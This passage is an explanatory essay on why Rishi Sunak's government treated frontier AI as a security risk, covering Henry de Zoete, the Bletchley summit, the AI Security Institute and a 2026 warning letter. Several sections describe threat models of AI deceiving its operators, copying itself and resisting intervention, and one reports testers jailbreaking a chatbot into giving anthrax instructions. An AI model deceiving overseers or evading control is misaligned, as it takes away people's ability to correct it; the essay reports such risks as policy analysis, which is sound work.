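# Henry de Zoete on why the Sunak government prioritised frontier AI risk

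## De Zoete's role and how frontier AI reached the Prime Minister

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's British government made the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence a concern of the Prime Minister's own office. Between April and November it set up a team to test AI models, got three leading companies to promise early access to their models, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and founded the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI for part of that period and now runs AISI, has published very little about why the government did this, and most of the evidence about what persuaded Sunak comes from other people.

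De Zoete came to AI from politics and business. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that in both jobs he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser. He also founded companies, including Look After My Bills, which automatically switched households to cheaper energy tariffs. It won £120,000 for 3% of its shares on the BBC programme *Dragons' Den*, and the owner of GoCompare bought it in 2019. From 2020 to 2024 he sat on the board of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. His official GOV.UK biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists him as adviser on AI to the Prime Minister and Deputy Prime Minister in 2023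 and 2024, a civil service post, and credits him with leading the UK's AI strategy, including the summit and the creation of AISI. He returned to government in March 2026 as an adviser on investment and AI. In August he became AISI's Director, replacing an interim head who went back to the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

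The government's vocabulary dates from the same year. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Misuse risk* is the danger that someone uses AI to cause serious harm, for example in a biological or cyber attack. *Loss of control* is the danger that an advanced AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of how a model behaves or what it can do, including anything dangerous. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that for the government's evaluations, officials should get a model in whatever form the public will get it (*Oral evidence*, 2023). If a company plans to offer a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot, but if it plans to release the whole model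 for anyone to modify, they need the whole model. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised data), testers must try that too.

### From the ChatGPT demonstration to the Taskforce

Britain had a National AI Strategy from September 2021, according to *UK AI Strategy* (2024), a briefing by the think tank Demos and the research centre GovAI. Clifford arranged Sunak's introduction to the new generation of models about a year later. According to *Matt Clifford*, a newspaper profile by Clarke (2025), Reid Hoffman, an American investor then on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford a demonstration of ChatGPT after a board meeting in the summer of 2022, some months before its public release. Clifford asked whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments, and he had not. Clifford had just become chair of a new government research agency, and he used his contacts there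 to put Sunak, who was not yet Prime Minister, in touch with Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder.

The demonstration impressed Sunak, but several of Clarke's sources said that he did not at first grasp its implications, and that the worldwide reaction to ChatGPT that November caught him off guard. The sources are anonymous, and the article is a profile of Clifford that presents him as the first to see those implications. But if the sources are right, a private demonstration by the technology's maker was not enough to worry Sunak, and his concern came from something later.

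The first institutional step was the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large model, trained on very broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) dates the taskforce to April 2023 and reports that the government modelled it on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. The technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth became its chair in June; the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), mentions that he had agreed to sell holdings in companies that build such models. The advice that led Sunak to create the team is hard to trace. But the taskforce began a month before the meeting that Sunak now describes as the turning point, so that meeting may explain the summit but cannot explain the whole policy.

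### The May 2023 meeting

In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street together. The two detailed accounts of what happened in the Cabinet Room disagree.

Sunak gave his account in 2026, some thirty months after the summit, to Microsoft's president Brad Smith in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons. As he remembers it, the three men told him that even they had begun to be surprised by how fast the technology was improving. They also said that it brought new risks, which would arrive during his time in office, and that political leaders should start thinking about them. Sunak reflected overnight and told his team the next day, "We need to do something about this." He decided that world leaders needed their own forum on the subject, and that private companies had to be there too because they were building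 the technology.

Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that it was Sunak who raised the risks, surprising his visitors after a polite discussion of economic opportunities. He asked why they had signed a declaration that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to a summit, which TIME says Britain was already planning for November, and got each of them to agree that the Taskforce could test their newest models before release, a deal no government had struck before.

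The accounts differ on who raised the risks and on whether the idea for the summit came before the meeting or out of it. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces what appears to be the official summary of the meeting. According to that text, "the PM and CEOs discussed the risks", from disinformation and national security up to existential threats. This confirms that the most extreme risks were discussed, but not who raised them. A commenter on the forum pointed out that the phrase "existential threats" is not a quotation from Sunak.

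Both accounts have weaknesses. Sunak was in the room and speaks under his own name, but he was recalling a conversation from three years earlier, and he has since taken a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies in the story (Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, *Advice Letter*, 2025). He also advises Microsoft, whose president was asking the questions. His version favours the executives, showing them volunteering an awkward truth. TIME's sources spoke closer to the event but anonymously, and their version favours Sunak. The timing in their version is also uncertain, because the declaration sounds like the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023, but TIME places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech of 12 June, roughly a week before the statement came out. The three men may already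 have signed it, and Sunak may have known, or someone may have remembered the question as coming earlier than it did.

The accounts of who spoke first could both be partly true, since the executives may have arrived with a warning and found a Prime Minister who already had questions about it. The accounts of the summit's origin are harder to reconcile. TIME's remark about existing plans could be hindsight, as its reporter would have known by 2025 that the summit had taken place in November. Sunak's memory of the next morning is specific, and his recollection that he gave officials six months fits a decision in late May, but he also places that push in "early '23", which does not fit. The meeting most likely turned a concern already present in Downing Street into a decision to hold a summit.

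Clifford's evidence to the committee on 8 November 2023 is the best check on Sunak's account, because he gave it six days after the summit and on the parliamentary record. He placed the decision "in the summer", a little later than Sunak does, though the dates are consistent if he meant the public announcement in June. The two accounts differ more in how they explain the decision. Sunak describes a conversation that struck him. Clifford, asked by the committee's chair what "safety" meant, gave an argument about the technology, which he attributed to Sunak: existing models had surprised their makers, far more expensive ones would arrive in 2024, nobody could tell beforehand what those would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use them. Both accounts include the makers' surprise at their own systems, which is probably the best-supported explanation of what moved Sunak.

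Clifford was not a neutral witness either. He had spent the autumn promoting the summit to other governments. He told the MPs that he had joined the department only ten weeks before, around the end of August. His formal role therefore began after Sunak had made the decision, so anything he knew about Sunak's thinking in May and June came from informal contact or from other people.

### From the announcement to Bletchley

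The government announced the summit in June 2023, around the time of Sunak's visit to Joe Biden in Washington. Sunak says Biden told him that Britain was a good place to hold it and promised to send the Vice President. The resistance came from British officials, who were nervous about having only six months to organise the first global meeting on the subject. Sunak summed up their reaction as "That's brave, Prime Minister", in the style of the sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*, and says they doubted whether the government could manage it.

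On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", and announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the phrase meant. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and the most valuable thing these companies own. The companies refused. Officials then realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded it had been a mistake.

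Clifford, however, told the MPs that the government had "not asked at this stage for full model weights" because the tests did not need them. The phrase "at this stage" may allow for an earlier request that officials had since withdrawn. On a plain reading, though, his answer contradicts TIME's report, which is a reason to be cautious about the official version of other episodes from the same months. Clifford and TIME agree that the companies would keep no logs of what the government's testers typed.

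In September the Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Clifford and his fellow summit representative Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford, spent the autumn negotiating with governments and companies. The most delicate question was whether to invite China, and Sunak's recollection is the main source for how he decided. He says he wrestled with it and discussed it with Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan. Leaving China out would have been "the path of least resistance", he says, but he invited it because it was the other great power developing the technology. He kept some sessions for a smaller group of allies.

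In late October, a week before the summit, Sunak made his case to the public in a speech at the Royal Society, and the government published papers on the risks of frontier AI. From this point, the reasons he gave publicly are documented and don't depend on anyone's memory. The reception was mixed. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill thought Sunak deserved credit for trying, but described a turbulent run-up in which critics attacked the narrow guest list and the gloomy choice of subject.

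The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Clifford called the first shared statement of what frontier AI is and what risks it carries. They also agreed to a state-of-the-science report led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. On the second day, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. This agreement was not legally binding, and Clifford acknowledged to the MPs that any of the companies could in theory withdraw the next day. Sunak said on Tools and Weapons that the most important agreement was that countries would develop the expertise to evaluate models independently of the companies.

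The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that same month. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, said that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at the same level until the end of the decade. He explained the need for it by repeating Sunak's phrase that companies should not be "marking their own homework". Taskforce researchers had opened each round table at Bletchley with demonstrations of their own early findings. Mian admitted that much of this work had not yet been reviewed by outside scientists. By November the Prime Minister had a team of civil servants who could examine for themselves some of the warnings he had been getting in May from the people who built the models.

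### What de Zoete witnessed

None of the accounts of the spring mentions de Zoete taking part. TIME reports that British officials sat beside Sunak in the Cabinet Room in May but does not name them. The GOV.UK biography and Trendall's article both say he started his Downing Street post in 2023, without giving a month, and Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* says he held it until July 2024. These sources do not show whether the creation of the Taskforce, the May meeting or the decision to hold a summit came before his appointment, so it would be wrong to credit him with persuading Sunak of anything that spring. The biographies do link him to the later work of preparing for Bletchley and building AISI, which he can describe first-hand. He was also Britain's co-lead negotiator for the follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024.

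De Zoete's private advice to Sunak has not been published, and his later appearances reveal little about it. Paris Peace Forum's *Henry de Zoete* lists him at a November 2024 round table on whether companies had kept their voluntary commitments, but does not report his remarks. His post on X announcing his return to government in 2026 was about making Britain a good place for technology companies.

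A later Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, did publish advice from de Zoete. On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, wrote as AISI's directors to warn that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). De Zoete had three more years of evidence by then, and what he told Sunak in 2023 may have been quite different.

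## The reasons for treating frontier AI as a national security issue

The letter of November 2026 is the fullest statement of the danger under de Zoete's own name. For 2023, the case has to come from the government he advised: Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, the risk papers that officials published around it, and AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers and officials worried that people would misuse frontier models or might lose control of them, and that either could happen before the government was ready.

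### Misuse

De Zoete's warning about misuse concerns cyber attacks. In 2026 he and Burnikell told Burnham how fast AI was improving at completing hacking tasks on its own. The government's argument in 2023 was more general and started from skill.

Few people can carry out a serious biological or cyber attack. Making a biological weapon requires scientific knowledge, laboratory experience, materials and equipment. Much of the knowledge is public, but it is scattered and hard for a beginner to use. A capable model could gather it, explain it at the right level and help when something went wrong. In a cyber attack, a model could do more of the work itself, because the work is all done on computers. It could search software for weaknesses and write code to exploit them, cheaply and many times over. Experts would then work faster, and some people who could not otherwise carry out an attack might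 be able to do so.

The department wanted AISI to test whether a model could "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". The relevant comparison is with what the attacker could do using a search engine and a library, because a model that repeats a textbook gives them nothing new.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the department wrote that the safeguards at the time could not stop a determined person. Users could find ways around the refusals. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company monitoring its use, and could train it to stop refusing.

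The October papers were cautious about weapons. One of them, an assessment looking ahead to 2025 that drew on the intelligence agencies' work, concluded that AI would mostly amplify existing threats rather than create new ones. An attacker would still struggle to get components, equipment and hands-on skill, although these obstacles had been shrinking and AI might reduce them further. On the government's evidence, the case was stronger for cyber attacks than for biological ones, where it depended on what later models would be able to do. Both were national security matters long before ChatGPT, but AI threatened to increase the number of people the security services had to worry about.

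### Loss of control

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote in 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The department had been more tentative in 2023, when it suggested that as AI systems became "increasingly capable, autonomous, and goal-directed", the people overseeing them might no longer be able to constrain what they did. A goal-directed system works towards an aim over many steps that it chooses itself, whereas a simple chatbot answers one question at a time.

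AISI was to look for abilities that would make such a system hard to stop, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself without help, and adapting to human attempts to intervene. Operators could not rely on tests if the system deceived them. Switching off one copy would achieve little if others were running elsewhere, and corrections would fail if the system found ways around them. The department added that these abilities might emerge unexpectedly, so a company could build them without meaning to.

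In October, officials had also described a less dramatic route that did not require the AI system to deceive anyone. Businesses and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing the same, until taking those decisions back became impractical.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out a threat to humanity's existence from future AI systems. It said that a model would first need to gain some control over systems with very large effects, such as weapons or finance, and then use them while defeating people's efforts to stop it. Many experts thought this very unlikely.

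Sunak took the same position at the Royal Society. He put loss of control last on his list of dangers and called it the most unlikely. He told the audience that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" it and that some experts thought it would never happen, but he mentioned it because it would be so bad. The department added that, according to "some experts", the consequences might be permanent. Governments usually improve safety rules after an accident, as they have with aircraft and medicines, but they could not do so after a permanent loss of control.

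### Speed

De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham in 2026 that "AI capabilities are advancing rapidly." In 2023, the evidence for this began with two OpenAI releases, ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored among the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers, while its predecessor had scored among the bottom tenth. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specially for the exam, so the result suggested that a better general model would improve at many things at once, and the improvements might include dangerous abilities that nobody had set out to build.

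OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, so the two systems' release dates make progress look faster than it was. This is hardly reassuring for a government, because the more capable system had existed for about seven months before the public learned what it could do.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword to the founding paper that ChatGPT's release was "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 shocked the United States into expanding its research and space programmes. The comparison is slightly odd because the Americans were surprised by a rival, while Donelan meant that progress in "a technology of our own creation" had surprised everyone, including its creators. Sunak says the company heads who visited him in May 2023 admitted that it had surprised them too. According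 to News Times' *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in AI* (2026), he also remembers them warning that faster progress would matter greatly for jobs, how countries are run and their security.

The founding paper made that surprise the basis of AISI's mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. If a model's developers cannot predict what it will be able to do, officials are unlikely to manage it either, and they will have to test each model as it appears. The next model might have been a disappointment, in which case preparing for it would have wasted some money. But if it was a leap forward and the government had not prepared, criminals might have understood it first.

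Ordinary policy-making looked too slow to keep up with AI progress. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators spent much of 2023 adding rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had barely addressed. Sunak concluded that Britain should build expertise before legislating, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Someone equally alarmed by the speed of progress could argue instead that a slow legislature ought to start early.

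### From the risks to state testers

The step from these dangers to a government testing body can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. The abilities of frontier models are rising, and nobody can reliably predict what the next one will be able to do.
2. Some of the harms that these models might make possible would be catastrophic.
3. Companies should not mark their own homework.
4. Some of the necessary tests require secret knowledge that only the state holds.
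5. Therefore the state needs its own testers.

To support the point about companies marking their own homework, the department observed that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, and that most of this work took place inside the companies that built them. There was no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. OpenAI, for example, let an outside nonprofit test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and the testers found that it could not. But OpenAI chose the testers and decided how much access they got. The department wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and TIME later described AISI's researchers as free of the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

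Secrecy matters because testers may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model is dangerous. If a model gives a detailed answer to a question about a weapon, someone has to know whether the answer is correct and which missing detail would have stopped an attacker. Government scientists may know this from classified work, but they cannot simply share it with a company, because the information is itself dangerous.

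This is a good argument for a small, specialised unit, but it does not justify everything AISI set out to do. Finding out whether a model deceives its operators requires no state secrets, and neither does studying bias or the psychological effects of chatbots, both of which were on the department's list. Universities or independent laboratories could do that work if companies gave them access. For those subjects, the case for a state body depends on the need for independence and on the government's ability to get access that a university could not.

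The premise about catastrophe is the weakest because it is ambiguous. It could mean only that certain harms would be terrible if they happened, which is true of any successful biological attack, with or without AI. The argument needs the stronger claim that frontier models make such harms appreciably more likely, which nobody had shown in 2023. The intelligence assessment suggested that the main obstacles to biological weapons were still physical, and there was no agreed way to estimate the probability of losing control of AI.

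Somebody also has to act on the dangers that testers discover. AISI was not a regulator, would not declare any model "safe", and took no responsibility for release decisions. Companies gave it access voluntarily. The department expected it to work as "an early warning system", but admitted that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model could do. Even a very good AISI could show that a model had a dangerous ability more confidently than it could rule one out, because failing to find an ability does not prove that it is absent.

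### The objection that the worst cases were speculative

Sceptics objected that ministers were basing policy on imagined disasters while AI was already causing everyday harm. The government conceded part of this. Donelan wrote that the existence of some of the risks was "contentious and polarising", and she quoted the mathematician and Bletchley Park codebreaker I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The department also made societal harms one of AISI's testing priorities, alongside weapons and loss of control.

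Sunak replied that the worst outcomes, however unlikely, would have "incredibly serious" consequences, and that this was enough reason to prepare. As a hypothetical example, spending £100 million on testing would break even if it removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing £100 billion.

The same reasoning could justify spending on almost any imaginable catastrophe unless it also requires some evidence that the probability is more than negligible, and severity is not such evidence. A better defence of the spending is that testing was a way to look for that evidence. The department said that AISI would move the discussion on from "the speculative and philosophical" and make it more empirical. If the dangers were imaginary, tests of successive models would tend to show that dangerous abilities were not growing, and the government could spend the money elsewhere. This is a strong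 defence of inexpensive research, but a much weaker one of measures that would impose heavy burdens on everyone, such as banning a technology. Sunak's programme was mostly research, so it was easier to defend than his language about extinction might suggest.

### The letter of November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter to Burnham is the firmest record of what de Zoete tells a prime minister. Much of it concerns the pace of change. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, which means the length was growing more than fivefold a year instead of nearly threefold. The strongest models released since then were improving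 faster still. The AI minister had given Parliament the five-month figure in September (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*), so the government already knew about this part of the letter.

The letter's main subject is AI that helps to build AI. De Zoete and Burnikell saw evidence that this was already speeding up development. According to Faisal, they cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That figure measures how heavily OpenAI uses its agents, and is a weaker measure of how much good research they produce. De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965.

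They made two claims about the limits of safety methods. The first, that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as intended, is about current models. It does not mean that those models usually misbehave, because even a technique that works nearly every time does not ensure consistent behaviour. The second is that, as AI development becomes more automated, there is "no reliable evidence" that present techniques "can ensure the safety of more capable systems". Success with today's models is therefore a poor guide to what will happen with stronger ones. They combined this concern with the pace of progress to warn that capabilities could outrun human oversight on "the current course" of development.

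Burnham went further than his advisers, de Zoete and Burnikell, whose wording was more guarded. He told MPs that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months", and said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The letter also had a public purpose, since Burnham asked AISI to publish it on the afternoon of his announcement. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, so the letter probably condenses advice he had been getting for some time.

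The 2026 letter repeats parts of the 2023 case. The department had already written that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe", which is close to the letter's conclusion and rather less hedged. But the possibility of AI creating more powerful AI, which in 2023 took up one sentence at the end of a list of things that AISI might track, was now the centre of the warning. Sunak had called loss of control the most unlikely danger, and AISI's directors were now telling a prime minister that it could follow from the industry's current course.

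None of this shows that de Zoete held these views in 2023. He signed the letter jointly, as head of AISI, which has its own staff and test results, so the letter reflects what AISI was prepared to put in writing as well as what he thinks now.

Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and told MPs that some people in the laboratories were worried and thought that "intervention is needed". Sunak says he heard something similar from the same two men in May 2023. Unlike Sunak then, Burnham also had an assessment from the state's own testers, as the argument for AISI had called for. That assessment was only partly independent. AISI had measured the growth in cyber abilities itself, but the figure for how much OpenAI's research agents do came from OpenAI. One of the four principles Burnham proposed to the committee would address this by letting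 independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly while working inside the laboratories.

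## Other explanations, objections and the evidence since 2023

Sunak's critics had other explanations for his AI programme, and some thought he had focused on the wrong dangers. Events since then have settled much of the argument about the dangers, but much less of the argument about his motives.

### Legacy and Britain's place in the world

A week before the Bletchley summit, Gill suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might have decided that leading the world's response to AI was his best chance of a lasting legacy. It might also distract people from problems at home. This would explain why he rushed to hold an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. After the summit, Gill (2023) added Brexit to the explanation in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. Britain would now want to show it could offer a flexible alternative to the European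 Union's rules, although it would have less influence from outside the bloc.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces the concern with status back much further. It argues that ministers had long treated AI as a contest in which Britain came third, behind the United States and China, and that this ranking depended on one laboratory. Excluding DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2% to 1.9%. Britain also had only 1.4% of the world's computing capacity. Safety would appeal to a government in that position because testing frontier models costs far less than building them.

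Gill himself replied that Sunak should be taken at his word, particularly as the summit was unlikely to win many votes. That counts against an electoral motive but not against a wish for a legacy, which politicians often pursue in areas that voters ignore. A stronger reply is that ambition explains why Sunak wanted to lead on something, but not why he chose to focus on weapons and loss of control. Gill called him a techno-optimist, and an investment conference would have suited that outlook better. The legacy explanation fits the summit well but the testing team less well, because most of the team's work would happen out of sight and after he had left office.

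### Whether the companies set the agenda

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attended the first day at Bletchley. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he reported the suspicion that the big American companies were calling for regulation in order to keep out smaller competitors, which would be a form of regulatory capture. Critics could point to the meeting in May 2023 and to Sunak's public conversation with Elon Musk after the summit, in which Gill found the prime minister "oddly deferential". Some people in the industry share the suspicion. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that "fear-based marketing" is probably the most effective way for a company to justify keeping control of AI to itself.

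Sunak created no licences and passed no AI law, and testing was voluntary, so the companies could abandon it whenever they liked. If they wanted rules that would shut out competitors, they did not get them. The outcome better fits a different version of the theory, in which the companies wanted to look responsible without accepting binding rules.

Sunak's and Clifford's later jobs have made the suspicion worse. Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, and Clifford has since joined the company too. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described Clifford's new post as "a global lobbying role". She called his plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI, "a clear conflict of interest". She objected to what he might do now and did not allege that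 he had acted improperly in 2023.

The official advice on Sunak's job at Anthropic is more useful on motives. According to *Business Appointment Application* (2025) by ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, Sunak never met Anthropic alone while he was Prime Minister. Anthropic's chief executive was one of several guests at the Downing Street meeting, which the committee dates to 24 May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision Sunak had made about Anthropic specifically. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, though it accepted that his policies might have benefited a company like Anthropic. It barred him from lobbying the British government on the company's behalf for two years after he left office. Sunak told the committee that Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, and that he would give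 his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

Sunak's job at Anthropic, which he took two years later, is weak evidence of what he wanted at the time. Anthropic would have had good reason to hire a former prime minister known for taking AI risk seriously, whether he had been sincere or calculating. Evidence that he had discussed a job while making the policy would be much more damaging, as would a decision that favoured Anthropic over its rivals. The committee found neither, but it relied largely on what Sunak, the Cabinet Office and the company told it, and it could not have detected a hope he never voiced. People were already discussing the idea at the time, as Gill mentioned speculation about a Silicon Valley job for Sunak within days of the summit.

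However, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after taking over the Taskforce. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and when he spoke to News Times in 2026, it looked as though it might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth would not have sold if he had been trying to get rich from the policy, though his sale is not evidence about Sunak's motives.

The critics have a better argument, which doesn't require anyone to be corrupt, that most of the people who knew in spring 2023 what the next models could do worked for the companies building them. These people may have been sincere, but they also benefited when a government believed their products were powerful enough to be dangerous. Sunak had few ways of checking what they told him, which was a reason to doubt the warning and also a reason to hire his own testers.

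### Present harms and Martin's middle position

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. They argued that AI was already hurting people, for example when an algorithm got someone sacked or denied them a loan because of where they lived, and that the people affected had no place at Bletchley. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it was not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his healthcare plan.

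The usual reply is that a government can work on both, and AISI has done so to some extent. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists research on fraud, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and whether chatbots misinform voters. AISI also ran large experiments on political persuasion and found that chatbots could shift people's opinions. Disinformation therefore got some of the attention the critics wanted. But when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said AISI would not focus on bias. Discrimination, which many of the critics cared about most, became the responsibility of other bodies.

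Martin divided the people at Bletchley into "doomers", who feared human extinction, optimists, who thought the dangers fairly mild, and, between them, "securo-pragmatists" like himself. He thought AI brought separate problems, some already here and others on the way, including larger cyber attacks and easier access to biological weapons. In his view these were manageable but needed different remedies, so there was no single thing called AI safety. He wanted companies to build systems secure from the start, and to be liable when they did not.

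Martin's main worry was that talk of extinction would divert governments' limited effort from more ordinary problems, as he thought had happened in cyber security. Ten or twenty years earlier, governments had warned of a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while paying less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale. The precedent is a good one, but it counts against only part of Sunak's programme, because Martin accepted the threats from cyber attacks and biological weapons and called the government's published risk analysis credible. He objected to the prominence given to extinction, where he thought Sunak's messaging had "faltered slightly".

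The critics and the government disagree about whether the threat assessment led to the policy or was used to justify it afterwards, whether the threats were real enough to act on in 2023, and whether a state body without legal powers can test companies independently.

### Whether the assessment or the policy came first

The timing supports the critics. The government launched the Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, which sounds more like industrial policy than defence against a threat. Sunak announced the summit in June. The government did not publish its risk papers until 25 October, the day before his speech at the Royal Society, so the published assessment cannot have prompted the Taskforce or the summit. Ministers may have seen secret assessments earlier, but there is no public evidence that they did.

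However, the papers do not read like a pretext for a summit. Officials who wanted only to justify one would be unlikely to write that AI would mostly amplify existing threats, or that many experts thought a threat to human existence very unlikely. Sunak probably became worried because of what AI developers told him and what he could see for himself, and acted before his officials had assembled the evidence. De Zoete, who may know, has not said publicly whether this is right.

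### Biological weapons

Early experiments partly supported the sceptics. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, who answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The research institute RAND reported the same month that teams playing attackers produced plans that were not significantly more workable when they had a chatbot to help them. These studies were small and tested the models of 2023, so they could not rule out a modest effect, or a larger one from later models.

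Later models have done better. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, found that AI was helping people without expert training succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. According to Transformer, the research group SecureBio judged in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could help solve practical problems in virology experiments at a level "above expert". These findings matter because officials in 2023 had expected the need for hands-on skill to remain one of the obstacles protecting the public.

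Safeguards have not reliably kept such help from people who should not have it. In May 2026, News Times watched testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. AISI said it had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. In October, AISI reported on removing dangerous material from training data as one possible remedy for specialised models that anyone can download. This worked well on protein models, but the effect might not last if someone trained the model further.

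The 2023 worry about knowledge therefore looks justified. It is still unknown whether a model would enable an untrained person to make and use a working weapon. No responsible scientist can run the full experiment, so governments will have to judge from tests that use harmless substitutes.

### Cyber attacks

The evidence is much stronger for cyber attacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weakness planted for the model to find. According to the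 technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to know whether a model could discover a way through a properly designed company network for itself.

Two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reports the run counts, times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
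|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

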